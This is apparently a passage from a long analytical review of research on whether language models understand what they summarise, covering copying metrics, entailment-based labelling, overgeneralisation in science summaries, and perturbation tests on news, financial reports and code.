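The density of 12.1 comes from a 2022 model. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) report coverage and density for nine later models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, and for several small models they trained on larger models' summaries.

| Who wrote the summaries | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.81 | 2.07 |
| Largest tuned GPT-3 | 0.92 | 12.1 |
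| Nine later large models, average | 0.83 | 2.70 |
| Small models trained on summaries by those nine | 0.93–0.97 | 5.97–16.34 |

The figures for writers and for GPT-3 come from Zhang and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts and articles, and an average may hide a model that copies heavily. Even so, a drop from 12.1 to 2.70 is too large to dismiss, and it puts the later models close to the freelance writers. "Language models just copy sentences" describes the later models poorly, though it was a fair description of many summaries in 2022.

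The small models learned from summaries with little copying but still copied a great deal. How much they copied depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues ranked the training summaries. Density reached 16.34 when they ranked by ROUGE, which rewards shared words, and 6.73 when they used their own ranking by information content. Rewording without mistakes is presumably harder than copying, so a small model may copy the source's phrases instead. If so, low density is some evidence of a model's skill with language, but not of whether it has understood the whole text.

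Scientific summaries show a larger gap between people and models. Review articles in some journals annotate their references with a sentence about why each paper matters. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 of these annotations, mostly from biology and medicine, and had five open models summarise the abstracts of the same papers. They gave each model five examples and told it how long the researcher's annotation was.

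| Share of summary not found in the abstract | Researchers | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 46% | 33–40% |
| Two-word runs | 86% | 74–82% |
| Three-word runs | 95% | 88–93% |

The models reused more of the abstract's vocabulary but seldom kept three of its words in a row, so they weren't lifting sentences. They seem to have reworded the abstract closely, although the counts can't confirm that.

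The comparison slightly favours the researchers. As Lyu and Ke point out, they may have read the full paper, and any word they took from its body would count as new if the abstract lacked it. Their summaries were also shorter, averaging 25 words, while the models' averages ranged from 29 to 153 despite the stated target. Many summaries of papers open with phrases like "this study demonstrates", which count as new and make up a bigger share of a short text. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 averaged 29 words and only 35% of its words were new, while gpt-oss averaged 62 words and reached 39%. Lyu and Ke also used smaller open models and switched off step-by-step reasoning in three of them, so the results don't necessarily apply to the strongest systems.

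*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of five models from 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. Its seven linguistic measures do not include coverage or density, but two of them are relevant here. In all five of the paper's collections, which range from novels to European law, the models kept closer to the order of the source and used a less varied vocabulary than people did. Longer summaries do not fully explain the difference in vocabulary, since it remained when Liu and colleagues measured variety within a moving window of text.

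These results suggest that newer models still rely on the source's structure, even if they no longer copy much of its wording. Neither result amounts to copying, since a model could keep the source's order and reword every sentence, or copy sentences and shuffle them. Repeating a technical term also lowers variety, but may make a summary clearer. Without densities for the newer models, it is unclear whether the most recent ones have closed the remaining gap with human writers.

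### Names, terms and length

A careful writer has no good substitute for "Harwick" or "£2 million", and a specialised text may contain many such words. *SinBrief* (2026), which describes a system for summarising legal documents in Sinhala, gives an extreme case. The system's summaries had a coverage of about 0.96, close to the 1.00 scored by programs that copied whole sentences from the same documents, but a density of only about 3, compared with about 8 for those programs. The system evidently took nearly all its words from the source, probably partly because of the legal vocabulary, but rarely in long runs.

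*SinBrief* concludes that its system writes more novel text than any of the alternatives. The density scores support that, but two other abstractive systems had lower coverage, between 0.86 and 0.91, so more of their words were new. Densities are hard to compare across languages or kinds of document because they depend on how long the source's sentences are and how much a language expresses in one word. Complete copying scored 8 on these Sinhala documents, while the tuned GPT-3 reached 12.1 in English without copying everything.

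Counting only long runs removes most unavoidable matches. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on preventing models from reproducing copyrighted text, adds up copied runs of at least six words. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) starts at five because shorter runs often match by coincidence. However, it searches an enormous collection of text, where coincidences are far more common than in a single article. A threshold can also exclude real copying. In the copied Harwick summary, a six-word minimum would catch the opening run of eleven words but miss "Repairs would cost £2 million", which is also verbatim.

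The length of the source matters too, because a long document contains more words for a summary to match by accident. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, object that the usual count treats a 20-word summary with half its words new in the same way whether the source has 100 words or 10,000. They propose a score that takes both lengths into account. If $S$ and $O$ are the numbers of words in the summary and the source, and $c$ is the share of the summary's words that overlap with the source, then

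$$SA=\frac{2SO}{S+O}\,(1-c)^3.$$

In the paper's own example, the score barely corrects for the length of the source, rising only from about 4.2 to 5.0 when the source grows from 100 words to 10,000. Doubling the summary to 40 words, with half of them still new, raises the score to almost 10. The first factor cannot exceed twice the length of the summary, so for long documents the score rises mainly with summary length.

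Katwe and colleagues also divide $(1-c)^3$ for a model's summary by the same quantity for a human one. Cubing greatly enlarges small differences. On one set of news articles, human summaries had an average overlap of 0.83 and those of the model Pegasus 0.75, and the typical ratio was 3.74. The researchers treat high ratios as a warning of invented content, but accurate paraphrase would raise the ratio in the same way. In one passage they interpret a high ratio as a sign of too little rewording, which contradicts their formula. They tested the scores on 100 articles with four small, older models. For now, coverage and density are easier to interpret, provided the summaries being compared are similar in length.

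### Near-copies and copying from elsewhere

All these measures require words to match exactly, so a small edit can hide a lot of copying. For example, a copied sentence of 20 words has a density of 20. If the model replaces the tenth word with one that isn't in the source, the sentence splits into copied fragments of 9 and 10 words, and density falls to about 9. Coverage falls only from 1 to 0.95.

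Such changes may be copying errors rather than deliberate paraphrase. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce passages exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of three commercial models on contracts, succeeded in only 56% of cases, and none of the three got above 80% on literature. A summary could therefore have a moderate density because the model made mistakes while quoting. Different forms of a word cause a similar problem. In the comprehension summary of the Harwick item, "repair" does not count as copied because the item has "repairs". Some programs reduce words to their stems before comparing them, and that alone can change the result.

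A phrase counts as "novel" if the source doesn't contain it, even if the model copied it from elsewhere. Lyu and Ke checked how often their models reused three-word runs from the five example summaries in the prompt. Most of the generated summaries contained none, but at least one consisted entirely of such runs. The standard count would have treated these runs as novel unless they also occurred in the source abstract, and it would do the same with phrases that a model memorised in training.

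### Prompts, settings and repeated runs

A model's score also depends on how people prompt and train it. To reduce unsupported statements, *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) prompts models for answers that copy heavily from a supplied text, then trains a model to prefer such answers. A high density from that model would reflect its developers' decision to train it to copy.

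Copying can increase without further training. In *BLooP*, Iyer and Caragea (2026) change only the step that chooses the next token. They add a fixed bonus to the score of any token that would form, with the previous token, a pair found in the source. For one version of Llama the bonus was 3, which multiplies the token's odds against any token without a bonus by $e^3$, or about 20. The network then copies more wording, although its parameters, and therefore whatever understanding it has, are unchanged.

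Asking a model to copy less may not work as well. *Experiments In Meme Tracking*, by the news-monitoring GDELT Project, used Google's Bison model to summarise news from 2023. Its summary of a Russian article about Taiwan's vice president was almost entirely copied, and adding "in your own words" or "Do not copy any of the text" to the request made little difference. The project's *Prompt Evolver & The Limits Of Prompt Engineering For LLM-Based Summarization* found that GPT-4's summaries of the same text remained very similar under widely different instructions. Newer models follow instructions better, so this may no longer hold. A model that fails to reword a text when asked may still understand it.

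The choice of article made a bigger difference. Given the same prompt, Bison copied most of a CNN report about a warship in the Black Sea, but far less of another CNN report, about Ukraine's counteroffensive. The GDELT Project also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less probable tokens more often when it is raised. Raising it did not consistently reduce copying. The summary of the warship report was nearly all copied at 0, a little more than half copied at 0.4, and entirely copied at 0.99. For the counteroffensive report, runs with identical settings sometimes included different facts.

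The project marked copied passages by eye in a handful of articles, so these results are examples more than measurements. They do show that a single summary is weak evidence of how much a model usually copies. ChatGPT's summary of the warship report contained fewer verbatim passages, but some of the rest was the report's wording with small substitutions, such as "via" for "through" and "heading" for "traveling", which lower density without adding anything.

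### Reading a high or low score

A long shared run is good evidence that the wording came from the source, because two writers rarely use the same eleven words in a row by chance. However, if the text was in the model's training data, the model could in principle have reproduced it from memory. In either case the model may still understand the text, since professional summary writers also cut and paste. A high density is therefore a reason to check which passages the model chose and whether it dropped a qualification that changes their meaning.

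A low density rules out the simplest explanation, that the model spliced together long passages. Rewording, recall and comprehension all remain possible, and recall becomes a bigger worry because invented statements tend to use new words. The nine models in *SCURank* came close to the freelance writers in density, but that doesn't show they worked in the same way, since very different summaries can have similar scores, as the Harwick table shows.

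Scores also describe groups of summaries better than single ones. On average, 46% of the words in Lyu and Ke's human summaries were new, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with 39% for gpt-oss, with a standard deviation of 9. A summary with 42% new words could easily have come from either. To describe a model's style usefully, a tester would need many sources, several runs on each, and human summaries of the same sources at about the same length. This would still measure only the model's use of words, so the next step would be to compare the meaning of its sentences with the source.

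## Telling rewording from generalising and drawing conclusions

A count of novel n-grams can't distinguish "Harwick shut its sole pool in March", which only rewords the item, from "organised swimming in the town has fallen apart", which adds to it. To tell them apart, a reader has to find the passage that supports each statement in the summary and compare their meanings.

### Labelling a statement

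Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Beyond Paraphrasing*, base this comparison on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pair each fact in the summary with a passage of the source. Trim details that appear on only one side, as long as this doesn't change the meaning.
2. If the passage still doesn't entail the summary's statement, mark the statement as not aligned.
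3. If each entails the other, the statement is a paraphrase.
4. If only the source entails the summary, ask whether both describe the same event. If they do, and the summary uses broader terms, it is a generalisation. Otherwise it is a conclusion.

Their main example starts from a news sentence: "Investigators are trying to piece together what led to the deaths."

| Summary statement | Does the source entail it? | Does it entail the source? | Same event? | Label |
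|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Investigators are attempting to figure out how the deaths occurred" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paraphrase |
| "Investigators are working on a case" | Yes | No, the case could be a burglary | Yes | Generalisation |
| "Mystery surrounds the death of two brothers" | Yes, after trimming | No, a mystery need not have investigators | No | Conclusion |

The source sentence doesn't identify the dead, so the annotator removes the two brothers from the last statement. The remaining claim, that the deaths are a mystery, follows from the source because investigators who are still piecing together a cause do not yet know it.

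In the Harwick item, "the town's water sports clubs have shrunk" generalises the sentence about the three clubs. "The diving club can't practise in the town's pool this summer" is a conclusion drawn from the leader's statement that the pool will stay closed. The "budget cuts" in the recall summary do not match any passage, so the procedure can also identify invented statements.

Some statements are harder to label. "Harwick cannot afford to repair its only pool" might be a paraphrase of the sentence about the £2 million, without the figure, or a conclusion from what the council says. A second annotator labelled three of the summaries and agreed with the first on 81.5% of labels when the pairs were already trimmed, and on 69.2% when the second annotator also had to trim them.

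A more serious problem is that the annotators compared each statement with one passage at a time. "Organised swimming in the town has fallen apart" draws on the clubs, the gala and the lifeguards together, and no single sentence entails it. Annotators following this procedure would mark it as not aligned, the same label they would give an invented statement. Zeweniuk and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method can therefore miss what Kintsch and van Dijk called construction, the kind of statement that gives the best evidence of having grasped a whole text.

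### How often people and small models go beyond paraphrase

Zeweniuk and colleagues applied the labels to 45 human-written summaries, each covering several news articles or several reviews of a business. If a statement matched more than one passage, they chose the fitting label that involved the least inference. This avoids crediting a writer with a conclusion that another source had already stated.

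Paraphrases made up 56% to 65% of the statements, depending on the collection. Generalisations made up 13% to 20% and conclusions 10% to 16%, for a combined 25% to 30%. The remaining 10% to 14% were not aligned. Of the aligned statements, 28% to 35% went beyond paraphrase. Reviews had the most generalisations, presumably because summarising many customers' experiences means describing what they had in common.

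The researchers then checked how much of this content also appeared in three models' summaries. For each of 26 topics, an annotator split the human summary into separate facts and looked for each one in the models' summaries.

| Share of human statements that the model's summary also contained | Paraphrases | Generalisations | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.0% | 34.1% | 30.9% |
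| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 55.6% | 35.5% | 33.1% |
| PRIMERA, an older summarisation model | 35.1% | 16.7% | 0% |

Zeweniuk and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models drew conclusions, only that the models often did not draw the same ones as people. Nobody labelled the models' own statements, because no data linked the models' summaries to their sources. The results therefore do not show that the models mostly reworded.

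People might also draw different conclusions from each other. Two summaries of the Harwick item would almost certainly both mention that the pool had closed, but one writer might conclude that swimming in the town had collapsed, and another that the council was in financial trouble. Their conclusions would differ even if they understood the item equally well. To know whether 31% is low, we would need to know what share of one person's conclusions appear in another person's summary, which the study doesn't report.

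The matching was also uneven. The annotator counted a model's "distress call around 2:45 p.m." as a match for a human generalisation about a call that afternoon, although the model kept the exact time. In another case, a model wrote that the investigation was ongoing, in the same words as a human statement labelled a conclusion. Unless the alignment missed a passage containing that information, this model did draw a conclusion.

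The percentages for conclusions must also be based on few examples. On one collection of six topics, GPT-4o mini matched 66.7% of the human conclusions, a higher percentage than for paraphrases, while Llama 3 8B matched none. Both models were small even in 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Frontier models against human summaries

Liu and colleagues tested much stronger models, all from 2026. Their five collections contain Chinese web novels, research papers with news reports about them, groups of news articles on one event, recorded conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers read six unlabelled summaries, one by a person and five by models. They rated each from 1 to 5 on four qualities, then ranked all six.

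The human summaries clearly beat those of all five models, with win rates from 0.66 to 0.90, where 0.5 would mean a tie. They led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led them by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence. The researchers also had the five models act as judges, excluding each model's verdicts on its own work, and the human win rates were slightly higher, at 0.70 to 0.95.

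This is surprising, because readers in Zhang and colleagues' study liked a 2022 model's news summaries about as much as freelance writers' summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that when people make a single overall choice, they reward fluency and overlook missing content. But their own win rates come from overall rankings, and human writers still came out ahead. Rating the four qualities first may have made the workers pay more attention to content. The difficulty of the sources probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary news articles. When Liu and colleagues divided their research papers into three groups by length, the human lead on informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest papers to 0.54 for the longest.

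The workers agreed with each other far more than Zhang and colleagues' readers had, scoring between 0.70 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because the researchers selected workers with similar judgement. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test of whether their ratings resembled those of experts, and the researchers later excluded workers whose ratings drifted away from the others'. The results are best taken as the judgement of careful readers with similar standards.

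Two of the differences in style fit the idea that models mostly reword. The models kept closer to the source's order, and in every collection their summaries were longer relative to the source. Rewording one sentence after another would produce both differences, whereas a good generalisation or conclusion replaces several sentences with one.

However, the prompts encouraged this behaviour. Four of the five prohibited adding information that the source lacked, and the news prompt explicitly ruled out conclusions absent from the articles. A model that followed these instructions would stay close to the text even if it could have inferred much more. Because Liu and colleagues did not label statements as paraphrases, generalisations or conclusions, we can't tell from their study whether people drew more conclusions than the models or simply chose better content.

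One of the researchers' smaller tests shows how hard conclusions are to check. They asked the five models to write an abstract of the paper itself, which no model could have seen in training, and listed eight errors. One was Gemini's claim that letting models judge their own work mainly raised their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers call this a reversal of their finding that the effect was on coherence and conciseness. But in their own figures, self-judging reduced the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, 0.06 on informativeness, 0.08 on coherence and 0.07 on conciseness. Gemini was right about faithfulness, which changed most. It may have worked this out from the figures or just misread the prose, and we can't tell which by comparing the abstract with the paper.

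### When the human writer knew more than the source

Many of the people who wrote the human summaries knew things that the models could not get from the source. For the conference talks, the human "summary" is the abstract of the speaker's paper, written by researchers who had done the work. The human summaries of research papers are news reports, whose writers could add background. If these texts seem more informative, the reason may be outside knowledge rather than better reading or inference.

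Liu and colleagues partly tested this objection. They split each summary into separate claims and used four automatic methods to check how many had support. When the methods could use both the source and the web, human summaries scored higher than the models' by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. When only the source counted as evidence, human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher on four collections, but on news reports about research they scored 0.69, while the models' scored between 0.72 and 0.75. So the objection is correct for science news, where the writers did add material from elsewhere.

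On the other four collections, outside facts can't explain why the source supported more of the human claims. They might still explain part of the human lead in informativeness, because someone who carried out a study knows which result matters most and will put it in the abstract.

The researchers also paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, under the same instructions as the models and without AI tools. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in every collection. For the talks, the informativeness lead rose from 0.35 to 0.39 points. These writers had not done the research they were summarising, which counts against the objection. But they could consult Wikipedia, books and academic papers, while the models had only the prompt.

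It is also unclear whether the workers read the novels in full. They had two hours for each summary, and according to the prompt a novel might exceed 100,000 Chinese characters, which most people could not read in that time. If the writers skimmed, and the raters probably did too, the human lead on novels is hard to interpret. Outside knowledge seems to account for some of the human advantage, but probably not all of it.

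### Asking the model to reason first

If a model stays close to the source because it starts writing at once, it might draw more conclusions when it has to work through the text first. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared giving GPT-4.1 a plain request for a summary with eight ways of making it reason. These included having it think step by step, make a plan, answer its own questions about the text, summarise the text in chunks, revise a draft, or write several drafts and pick the best. The researchers also gave the plain request to o1, o3 and GPT-5, which reason internally before they answer. The tests used 100 documents from each of eight collections.

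Revising a draft and choosing among several drafts brought the summaries closest to human-written ones, but only when the prompt contained no examples. With two examples, the plain request did better than any of the strategies.

The reasoning models' summaries resembled the human ones less but scored higher on automatic checks of faithfulness, with GPT-5 scoring highest. Across all 12 systems, those whose summaries were more similar to the human ones tended to be less faithful, with a correlation of −0.685. Human raters also found GPT-5 more faithful than the strategy of extracting key sentences before writing (4.42 against 3.98 out of 5), but much less concise (3.17 against 4.42).

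When Yuan and Zhang increased GPT-5's internal reasoning, its faithfulness scores fell, while its similarity to human summaries stayed about the same. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect varied between collections. They call this "over-thinking" the source, and suspect that a model that reasons too much starts to fill gaps that aren't there.

That may be right, but the automatic checks could be penalising good inferences. One of them estimates consistency sentence by sentence, so it may mark a valid conclusion as unsupported if the conclusion depends on several passages. The reasoning models were also relatively extractive, and a summary that keeps to the source's wording has fewer chances to introduce errors. The study did not count conclusions, so it can't show whether reasoning produced more of them.

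Liu and colleagues tried something similar with their newer models. They told each one to list the three to five most important claims in the source and find the evidence for each before writing. On 120 sources, the human win rate fell from 0.71 to 0.66 on informativeness and from 0.68 to 0.65 on faithfulness. Reasoning first seems to help a little, but humans kept most of their lead.

One of Yuan and Zhang's examples shows a different kind of failure, a generalisation that the source does not support. An article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommends a length of two to three inches for cooking and adds that raw pieces can be longer. When GPT-4.1 summarised the article in chunks, it gave two to three inches as the length for all sticks.

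### Generalising further than the source allows

"Generalise" can mean either weakening a claim or strengthening it. "The diving club has lost half its members" entails "a club in Harwick has lost members", because dropping the details weakens the claim. But "sticks for cooking should be two to three inches long" does not entail "sticks should be two to three inches long", because dropping "for cooking" extends the claim to all sticks. Zeweniuk and colleagues define generalisation in the first sense, but their labels occasionally fit the second. For example, they count one reviewer's wait of over 20 minutes as support for the statement that a restaurant's food takes too long.

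In science the second kind can do real harm, because a result usually holds for particular patients, doses and periods. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles that they summarised. They counted a summary's conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

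- It made a claim about a whole category without a word like "many" or "some", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

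Across all the models, the odds of containing a generalised conclusion were twice as high for a summary of an abstract as for the abstract itself. For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries written by experts for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely to generalise than the articles were, but the odds for the models' summaries were 4.85 times those for the experts'. Odds ratios exaggerate differences between common events, so this does not mean that the models generalised nearly five times as often. For example, if one group generalises in 20% of cases and another in 65%, the second generalises 3.25 times as often, but the odds ratio is about 7.4.

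Those two percentages are in fact the rates for the study's 100 medical abstracts and for ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Peters and Chin-Yee also report how many summaries broadened or narrowed the original conclusion. From these counts one can work out whether a model's generalising depended on what the abstract said:

| Share of summaries with a generalised conclusion | Abstract's own conclusions restricted (80) | Abstract already generalised (20) | Restricted, and prompt asked for accuracy (80) |
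|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 85% | 76% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 85% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 33% | 75% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 90% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 85% | 10% |

Llama 3.3 generalised about equally often whether or not the abstract did, which looks like a stylistic habit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly followed the abstract, and the other models fell in between. Peters and Chin-Yee treat the Claude models as an exception because these models' results did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was barely better than ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise.

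The last column shows that an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies made ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek generalise more, and DeepSeek's rate more than doubled. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded as a user would hope. Lowering the temperature was more reliable. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

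Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, praises the study but warns that its conclusions depend on a very specific definition of overgeneralisation. The warning is justified. In all eight sets of summaries from the older models, the number the researchers classed as broadened equals the number that switched from the past to the present tense, so changing "was" to "is" was evidently enough to count. For instance, the researchers counted it against Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it wrote that a kind of viral shedding "is common" at first where the abstract had "was frequent", a change few readers would call a distortion.

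Tense does seem to affect how widely readers think a result applies, though. In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions in different forms to 432 people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applied, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than bare present-tense ones, a modest difference.

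The same study offers a possible reason why models generalise. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the bare claims as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53. Asked how best to report a significant result of medium size, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use, while DeepSeek usually agreed with the people. Peters and colleagues tested opinions about sentences, not summaries, so this does not show that the newer models overgeneralise when they summarise. It does suggest that ChatGPT-5 would sometimes drop a qualification because it prefers the plainer sentence rather than because it overlooked the qualification.

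Preference training could be responsible if, as Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, raters reward confident, widely applicable answers and models learn to give them. They did not test this either. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on preferences, so such training can't make the habit inevitable.

People also overstate findings. Liu and colleagues cite *Beyond Paraphrasing* for the claim that language models' summaries "operate largely through sophisticated paraphrasing". That paper tested three models, two small and one outdated, and says that it cannot draw this conclusion. A human expert who overstates a finding may still have understood it, so one overstated sentence is poor evidence that a model did not understand what it summarised.

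Overstatement also comes in degrees. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) argues that the usual yes-or-no verdict on each claim does not suit statements that combine several findings, because such statements can smooth over the details to varying extents. "The drug helped most patients in the trial" might become "the drug helps most patients" or "the drug works", and the second version overstates the result more.

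A model that copied every sentence would get a perfect score on a test of overgeneralisation, because copied sentences keep their tense and their limits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low rate of overgeneralisation could therefore come from close rewording or from careful reading. Better evidence of understanding would be a model stating a conclusion in its own words and as broadly as the evidence allowed, such as writing "the drug works in teenagers" when summarising a review of forty trials but "the drug worked in this trial" when summarising a single trial.

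## Altering or withholding the source text

Comparing a summary with its source is not enough to show how the model produced it. "Harwick cannot afford to repair its only pool" could be a conclusion from the item or a guess about small-town budgets. A tester can find out by rewriting the item so that the council does have the money and requesting a new summary. If the statement disappears, it depended on that part of the source. The tester changed nothing else, so little apart from chance could otherwise explain the difference. Researchers call a deliberate change like this a perturbation.

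### One article in several versions

A full test of the Harwick item needs five versions:

1. The original, which the model summarises in two separate batches. The difference between the batches shows how much summaries vary by chance.
2. A rewording with the same content. The second sentence becomes "The council says it cannot find the £2 million that the work would take."
3. A version with one decisive fact changed: "Repairs will cost £2 million, which the council has already set aside."
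4. The same sentences in a different order, with the school's gala first and the closure last.
5. The headline alone, "Harwick pool to stay shut".

The tester should start a new conversation for every summary, so that the model can't refer back to another version.

Changing a fact takes the most care. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) gives three rules. The edit must change what the sentence states and not just its wording, the new detail must be of the same kind as the old one, and the result must be grammatical and plausible. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" becomes "nearly two thirds". The new fact must also fit the rest of the text. Harwick's council can have the money and still keep the pool shut all year, because mending a roof takes time. If the tester had written that the pool reopened in April, the leader's statement on Monday would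 make no sense. Shuffled sentences can need editing too, since a sentence about "the pool" can't come first unless it identifies the pool.

Suppose a model writes ten summaries in each batch, and the tester counts how many contain each of three statements. These results are invented for illustration:

| What the model received | The pool will stay closed this year | The council can't afford the repair | Organised swimming has collapsed |
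|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first batch | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Original, second batch | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Reworded | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Money set aside | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Shuffled | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Headline only | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The two original batches differ by two on the last statement, so the small differences after rewording and shuffling are not meaningful. Given only the headline, the model guessed in six summaries out of ten that the council was short of money, so finding that statement in a summary of the original is weak evidence of reading. But the statement almost never appeared when the item contradicted it, which is good evidence that the model read the sentence about the money. The last column is the best evidence of comprehension, because the model never guessed the collapse from the headline, and inferring it requires information from several sentences of the item.

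A model that relied on recall would instead have kept writing that the council had no money, and one that only reworded sentences would rarely have mentioned a collapse. Shuffling mainly exposes a model that takes whatever comes first, whose summaries would now open with the gala. It reveals little about recall, since shuffling won't affect a model that ignores the text.

### Rewording the sentences that matter

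In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2025) ran the rewording test on four collections of news articles and Reddit posts that came with reference summaries. For each sentence of a reference summary, a program found the source sentence with the most similar vocabulary. A Llama 2 model then reworded those source sentences and left the rest unchanged. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Dolly summarised both the original and reworded versions.

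On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the models' scores on ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with the reference summary, fell by between 21% and 32%. The researchers conclude that language models "are not consistent summarizers".

The scores don't quite support this. In one of the reworded sentences, "developed the deadly virus" became "contracted the fatal infection". If a model writes "fatal infection" and the reference summary has "deadly virus", its ROUGE score falls although the content is the same. BertScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, fell by less than 1% for three of the four models on the same articles. BertScore tends to vary little, so this doesn't prove that the content stayed the same, but it makes the 21% to 32% drop look much less alarming.

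Askari and colleagues also reworded sentences that did not matter to the summary, and found a much smaller effect. On the CNN articles, Llama 2's score for shared single words fell by 1.6%, compared with 7.1% when they changed the important sentences. The effect therefore depends on which sentences are changed. This is still consistent with the simpler explanation that the models reuse the source's wording, because they would reuse it mostly from the important sentences.

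Tracing each summary sentence back to the article gives more direct evidence. After the rewording, the models often drew on different sentences. But the models ran at settings that make their output vary, and the study did not run them a second time on the original articles for comparison. When the researchers repeated the test on a tenth of the data at a temperature of 0, the choice of sentences changed much less. They think the smaller sample may explain this, but so could chance variation in the main experiment. GPT-3.5 also summarised the original articles in September 2023 and the reworded ones in December, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

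Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. A Reddit user had written "this was five years ago (im 18 now )", which Llama 2 turned into "About five years ago, when I was 18 years old". A model that repeated the wrong age would have summarised the reworded post correctly. Student raters tended to prefer summaries of the original articles to summaries of the reworded ones, so the rewording probably did some harm. It is unclear how much of that harm came from the models misreading the reworded text and how much from faults in the paraphrases. All four models are now several generations old.

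### Shuffling financial reports

The main historical example of the shuffling test is *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 annual reports by American companies and used the section in which managers discuss the year's results, which averaged about 17,000 words. They matched each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the report, and called the summary sentence extractive if it copied its match nearly verbatim.

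Most of the extractive sentences came from near the start of the report. In GPT-4's summaries, over 60% came from the first fifth. The models may have picked these sentences only because they came early, or because these sections usually open with an overview. To test this, Cao and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs and asked for new summaries.

After the report's paragraphs were shuffled, GPT-4 still took more from the beginning, which was now an arbitrary set of paragraphs. Claude 2 drew evenly on all parts of the shuffled report but still tended to pick the paragraphs that had come first in the original, so it must have identified them by something other than their position. This is evidence that Claude 2 selected by content, although a program that looked for phrases typical of an overview could do the same.

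Shuffling also affected copying. The share of summary sentences taken nearly word for word from a single sentence of the report changed as follows:

| Model | Original reports | Shuffled reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 31% | 38% |
| Claude 2.1 | 42% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 28% |

After the paragraphs were shuffled, Claude copied more and GPT-4 copied less. Disconnected paragraphs may have given Claude less to combine, but that would not explain GPT-4's result. The researchers shuffled only 100 reports for GPT-4, and nobody summarised the original reports twice to see how much the share of copied text varies by chance. It is safer to conclude that the model that seemed to select better also copied more, which is another reason to keep the two questions separate.

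### Planting a change in a program

Computer programs are convenient source texts to alter because a tester can establish exactly what each version does. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) borrowed the method from software testing, where engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them. The researchers altered a number, a comparison or a whole statement, asked a model to explain the program in plain English, and checked whether a reader could identify the change by comparing the new explanation with the old one.

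In one example, a function called "get_min" returned the first item of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest item first. The altered version returned the last item. GPT-4 used the same sentence to summarise both versions, saying that the function returns the smallest element. In another example, a function printed customers' names and the money in their wallets. The researchers changed it to print the contents of the customers' shopping carts but left the label "Wallet:" in place, and GPT-4 still described wallet balances. In both cases, GPT-4 seems to have recalled what such a program normally does.

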